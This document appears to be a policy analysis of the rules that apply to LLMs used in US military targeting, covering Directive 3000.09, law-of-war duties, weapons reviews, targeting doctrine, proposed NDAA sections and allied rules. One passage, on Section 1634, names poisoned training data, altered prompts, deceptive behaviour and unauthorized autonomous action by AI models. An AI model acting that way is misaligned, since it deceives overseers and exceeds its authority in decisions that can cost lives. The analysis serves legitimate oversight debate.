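The updated directive has to be consistent with the memorandum's broader policy on AI. That policy requires agencies to adopt AI faster by removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to adapt commercial and open-source technology. It also requires AI to be reliable and controllable, and makes commanders accountable for its use. Officials could therefore argue for shortening senior review as an unnecessary barrier, or for keeping it as the way to ensure that a weapon is reliable. The memorandum doesn't mention the review or the rule on human judgment, so it doesn't decisively support either position.

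The memorandum is similarly unclear about what the directive covers. It ties the annual reviews to the evolving capabilities of "AI systems", a much wider category than weapons. It also defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to correct it. Bondar and Mande see this language as support for extending the directive to targeting software. It does give the Pentagon a reason to do so, but it does not instruct the Pentagon to bring decision support under the directive.

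Gallego (2026) wrote his June letter in response to this order. He asked about friendly fire caused by AI targeting recommendations, apparently on the assumption that the updated directive should cover recommendations as well as weapons. He also warned that a rushed update could weaken safeguards, that allies might restrict American access to their bases and airspace after an accident, and that an adversary might try to cause an accident for that reason. When he spoke to NOTUS later in June, he had not received a reply.

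As of December 5, 2026, three months after the deadline, the January 2023 text is still the latest public version of the directive, and there is no public report that the Pentagon has issued a revision. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees in Congress about any change within 30 days, but that notice need not be public. The Pentagon may therefore have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it.

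On September 30, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a new headquarters for drones and other uncrewed weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the Pentagon plans to nominate its commander by January 7 and have the command ready for initial operations by October 1, 2027. The article doesn't mention a revised directive. Unless a new version takes effect first, the command will have to decide which of its systems need senior review under rules that predate the military's use of LLMs.

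## Other rules that apply to targeting software

An LLM that ranks targets for an officer probably falls outside Directive 3000.09, but an officer who acts on its ranking must still follow the law of war. US forces must also follow their own targeting procedures. In June 2026, a Senate committee proposed a statute on AI in targeting.

### Duties in every attack

A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main duties. The United States never ratified the treaty but accepts many of its core rules as customary law, and the Pentagon's Law of War Manual applies similar duties to US forces.

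Distinction is the duty to attack only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The duty to take precautions means doing everything feasible to verify that a target is military, choosing weapons and timing that reduce civilian harm, and calling off an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. In 2023, the Pentagon revised its manual to tell commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

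These duties apply whether an analyst, a Harpy or an LLM picked the target. They don't require commanders to be right every time, because the law judges a decision on the information reasonably available at the time. If an LLM's summary describes a building as "an active naval facility" and leaves out that the record dates from 2013, a commander who reads only the summary may honestly believe the target is military. Whether the commander took enough precautions would depend largely on whether someone could feasibly have opened the record in the time available.

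Better software can make this duty stricter in practice. If a platform can compare a site with public maps in seconds, a staff that skips the comparison can hardly argue that it wasn't feasible. Commanders reportedly bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the Minab strike. If so, it would be similarly hard to argue that checking the intelligence wasn't feasible.

Proportionality is harder to automate. A program can estimate that a strike would kill 12 civilians, but the law gives no formula for weighing civilian lives against military advantage. The same number of deaths might be acceptable in a strike on an army's main command post and plainly excessive in a strike on one parked lorry. An LLM can draft a fluent argument either way, but the commander still has to judge whether the expected harm is excessive.

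The law of war sets no maximum error rate for targeting software and requires no particular test. A commander who relies on an untested model may be failing to take precautions, but investigators would usually establish that only after an attack goes wrong.

### Legal review of a new weapon

Lawyers review new weapons before anyone uses them. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" in some or all circumstances. According to *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026), the United States has conducted similar reviews as a matter of policy since 1974, now under Directive 5000.01. These reviews are separate from testing and from the senior review in Directive 3000.09.

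Reviewers ask whether any treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether its users can direct it at a military objective. They judge it by its normal or expected use. Phalanx is easy to judge, but a Harpy is harder because the answer depends on how well its signal library and search area keep it away from civilian transmitters.

An LLM in separate software may never get such a review. The American requirement applies to weapons and weapon systems, so it leaves the same gap as Directive 3000.09. The treaty's wording is broader, and a lawyer could argue that attacking targets from a list that an LLM compiled is a new method of warfare even if the weapons are not new. One objection is that maps, radios and weather forecasts also inform attacks, and nobody reviews those as weapons.

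A sensible dividing line would be whether the software's output ordinarily determines which targets forces attack. A weather forecast can delay a raid, but it doesn't determine which building is hit. An LLM that picks six sites out of 40 comes much closer to doing so, even if an officer approves its selection. States have not agreed on this or any other dividing line.

Even a lawyer willing to review a general-purpose model would struggle to describe its normal use, so lawyers would probably have to review each application separately.

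Wood and Hamilton point out that models benefit from retraining on current battlefield data, but that testing a version can take longer than building the next one. The lawyers may therefore be reviewing a model that is already out of date.

### Validation and estimates of civilian harm

American joint doctrine, the procedures that all the armed services share, adds checks on each target. For planned strikes, analysts develop a target by collecting what is known about it in a folder. Other analysts vet it by checking that the intelligence supports the description. The staff then validate it by confirming that a strike would be lawful, follow the rules of engagement and serve the commander's objectives. Valid targets go on a list in order of priority for the commander to approve. Since a target can change, staff are supposed to keep its validation current.

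The staff also estimate collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and civilian property near the target. The American method has five levels, and staff stop at the first level where the risk is low enough. They begin by checking what is near the target. At later levels they look for a weapon, fuse or angle of attack that would spare those surroundings. At the fifth level they estimate casualties, roughly as follows:

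expected casualties = area affected × people per unit of area × share of them likely to be hurt

If a weapon would hurt half the people in a 1,000-square-metre building beside its target, the casualty estimate depends on how the building is used. If the planning table gives ten people per 100 square metres for a school in the daytime and one for a warehouse, the estimate is 50 casualties for the school and 5 for the warehouse. A high estimate can mean that a more senior commander has to make the decision.

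The estimate depends on how staff label the building. If they list the school as a warehouse, they underestimate the harm tenfold. If they list it as a military building and target it, they may count no civilians inside. Even a careful estimate therefore gives little protection against the kind of error in the Minab database.

Ordinary software can do much of the damage estimate, and a commander can approve a target no matter who proposed it. Vetting and validation depend much more on analysis by people. They work best when one analyst writes a description and another can ask which report supports it and how confident the first analyst was. An LLM can answer both questions, but its answers may only sound plausible.

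Vetting also loses much of its value if the vetting analyst relies on the same LLM that wrote the description. Doctrine could fairly easily address this by requiring that the analyst work from the original images and reports, and that any text in the folder written by a model be marked.

### The Senate committee's proposal

The most direct attempt to regulate this software is Section 1647 of the annual defence policy bill, the National Defense Authorization Act (U.S. *Senate Bill 4784*, 2026). It would put many of Directive 3000.09's requirements into law and extend them to AI that supports a lethal attack without being a weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the text largely follows a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of one by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

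Section 1647 applies to AI that supports validating a target, deciding to engage it, acquiring it during an attack, or working out the timing and conditions of the strike. An LLM that ranks 40 validated sites for an officer would very probably be covered, since it supports the decision to engage. Coverage is less certain for an LLM that reads reports and proposes a new site, because the listed uses don't include developing or nominating targets. A lawyer could argue that the model supports validation if the people validating the site read its output. Coverage would then depend on who reads the output, which the platform's builders may not know in advance.

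One exception could undo much of this by exempting "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems" from the section's rules on human judgment and review. Its wording matches the directive's own exclusion, and Pentagon lawyers could argue that it covers an LLM on the Maven Smart System. The better reading is that it doesn't, because the section introduces the exceptions as categories of autonomous weapon systems, and a broad reading would defeat the purpose of the clause that covers supporting AI. Congress could remove the doubt by deleting the line that contains the exception.

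The section would require a legal review of the AI it covers, which would largely settle whether such software needs one in the United States. The under secretary for research and engineering, or someone else the defense secretary designates, would have to verify each system before development and again before fielding, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. This procedure is lighter than the directive's, which requires approval by three officials, but it would apply to systems the directive doesn't cover. The Pentagon would also have to keep records, as far as practicable, of target selection data, "decision logic" and operators' actions. An LLM's decision logic would be hard to record, and it also makes the directive's requirement for explainable technology hard to meet.

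Each verification would last three years and cover any "substantially similar variant". If a supplier delivered a new model every month and the Pentagon treated each as similar, one verification could cover 36 versions. The bill doesn't define "substantially similar", so, like the directive, it leaves unclear when a changed model needs a new review.

The bill also grades systems by risk. It grades an autonomous weapon by the danger to human life if it fails, but it grades supporting AI mainly by whether a failure would severely affect the system's mission or whether the system uses protected personal data. This test is odd for targeting software, because an LLM that wrongly described a school as a barracks could lead to many deaths while the wider mission went ahead. Officials might still put that LLM in the lower grade, where the testing requirements apply only as far as they are relevant.

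The director of operational test and evaluation would have to make sure that these systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. The director's office has lost about half its civilian posts, and its manual excludes generative AI. The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon's latest request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. Without more staff, the office could meet the new duty only by testing very lightly or delaying systems.

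The proposed incident repository is probably the most useful part for overseeing LLMs. The Pentagon would have to record cases in which AI selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody carried out the attack. For example, it would have to record a case in which an LLM proposed a clinic as a target and a reviewer rejected it. Over time, analysts could see which kinds of site a model gets wrong and how often people catch the errors. The repository would be internal, and the section doesn't require the Pentagon to publish any figures.

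A problem may first appear at the developer, which matters much more for general-purpose models than for guns. Section 1634 of the same bill would address this by requiring companies with large AI contracts to report poisoned training data, altered prompts, deceptive behaviour and unauthorized autonomous action by their models. They would have 72 hours to report an acute risk to national security. The duty would also apply to a contractor that builds on another company's model, as Palantir does.

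Section 1647 would forbid using AI to decide whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, unless another statute allows it. The Arms Control Association notes that, unlike a separate bill proposed by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from nuclear targeting. An LLM could therefore still help rank the targets of a nuclear strike, as long as people decided whether to launch it.

The section is less strict about narrow weapons. Ship-defence guns would be exempt from its policy and reviews when they engage equipment, such as missiles, in fast or massed attacks. The Harpy might not be covered either. Under one clause, a weapon doesn't count as autonomous solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find a class of target that an operator designated before launch. A manufacturer could try that argument, but terminal guidance normally means steering in the last part of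 a flight, and the Harpy's nine-hour search is much more than that.

The committee's bill still encourages the adoption of AI. Section 1647 makes it policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, and says that nothing in the section should prevent rapid deployment in a crisis or war. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the bill also directs the Pentagon to prepare for using AI agents "at scale and speed".

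### Where the bill stands

The Senate Armed Services Committee approved the bill 18 to 9 on June 10. A motion to begin considering it in the full Senate failed on July 14, with 50 votes in favor and 46 against, because it needed 60, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026). The House passed its own version 216 to 212 on July 22. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that most Democrats opposed the House bill over the war in Iran, and that House Republicans arranged to attach a disputed voter-identification measure to it.

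On September 18, the government watchdog POGO (2026) wrote that the two chambers were about to start negotiating a final text, and that the Senate might enter those talks with only the committee's version. As of December 5, it was unclear whether the chambers had agreed on a text or whether section 1647 had survived. A late agreement would not be unusual, since last year's bill became law on December 18, eight days after the House passed the compromise, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

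If these rules are in a directive rather than a statute, a defense secretary can rewrite them without Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Kelly's provision would effectively override the June presidential memorandum by preventing the Pentagon from removing people from the kill chain. Kelly nevertheless voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the war in Iran.

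### Allied rules and the UN talks

Britain regulates military AI according to its use and risk, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. In November 2024 its Ministry of Defence issued JSP 936, a directive on making AI in defence dependable. The directive covers AI across the ministry, so it applies to an LLM that ranks targets. It requires teams to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for oversight. Britain has also ratified Additional Protocol I, a treaty that requires it to conduct legal reviews of new weapons.

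Applying the same rules to payroll and targeting programs avoids the long argument over what counts as a weapon system, but such rules are too general to specify much about either kind of program. NATO's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which include traceability and reliability, have the same strength and weakness.

Since 2017, a UN group of government experts has met in Geneva to discuss lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its recent drafts describe them as systems that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. That description covers a Harpy and an LLM that launches drones by itself, but not decision support, where a person still selects the target or orders the attack. Any agreement built on it would therefore not govern an LLM that only ranks targets. The group was due to report to a conference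 of the treaty's members in November 2026. A UN General Assembly resolution of December 2024 addresses military AI more broadly but creates no binding rules for targeting software.

The table sets out which difference between narrow weapons and general-purpose models each set of rules deals with.

| Rules | Difference they address | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Law-of-war duties | A general model can propose any kind of target, and the duties apply to every one | How accurate the software must be |
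| Legal weapons review | Little; it suits weapons with a fixed use | Whether separate software counts, and what a general model's normal use is |
| Joint targeting doctrine | One model's error can spread to many targets, so people check each target | Whether those people rely on the same model |
| Senate section 1647 | Software without a warhead can still shape an attack | AI that proposes new targets, and frequent new versions |
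| British JSP 936 | A general model can do many jobs, so the rules follow the use | How much error is acceptable in each job |
| UN draft on autonomous weapons | None; it addresses autonomy | Decision support |

### Whether more rules are worth the delay

Opponents of new rules have a serious argument that reviews could delay needed updates. If an enemy changes its camouflage, an army may need a retrained model within a week, and a three-month review would keep an outdated, less accurate model in service. Rivals may not wait for such reviews. Russia was already launching dozens of V2U drones a day in 2025, whether or not their software chose the targets.

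Rules can also delay software that protects civilians. A program that checks whether a building is a school helps validate a target, so under section 1647 it would need the same two verifications as a program that proposes targets. Central Command's changes to its platform after Minab might have taken much longer under such a procedure.

Testing and record-keeping rules do more than add paperwork, even though commanders are already accountable under the law of war. The commander's duty doesn't help much when responsibility is spread across many people. One office failed to update a record, a company built the platform, a model wrote the summary, and a commander believed it. Each person involved may have acted reasonably on what they knew. Zampaglione, Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, warn of an accountability gap when AI takes part in such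 judgments. The rules narrow that gap because they give particular people something to do before the attack and leave evidence for investigators afterwards.

Wood and Hamilton oppose simply cutting reviews, and note that many rules that look unnecessary exist because of past accidents, some of them deadly. They propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defence companies, which could consult them as they wish, so that most of a review is done by the time a weapon is ready. This could work well for a drone maker, which knows what it is building. It would suit the developer of a general-purpose model less well, because the developer may not know which headquarters will use the model or for what. The advisers would be more useful at Palantir, or with the military staff who connect a model to the target list.

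The case for each rule depends on how burdensome it would be. Logging a model's answers and recording near misses would hardly slow a strike, and would let the armed forces measure things that nobody can measure now. Requiring senior officials to approve every monthly version would be far more burdensome, so it would be better to use automatic tests to decide which new versions need another review.
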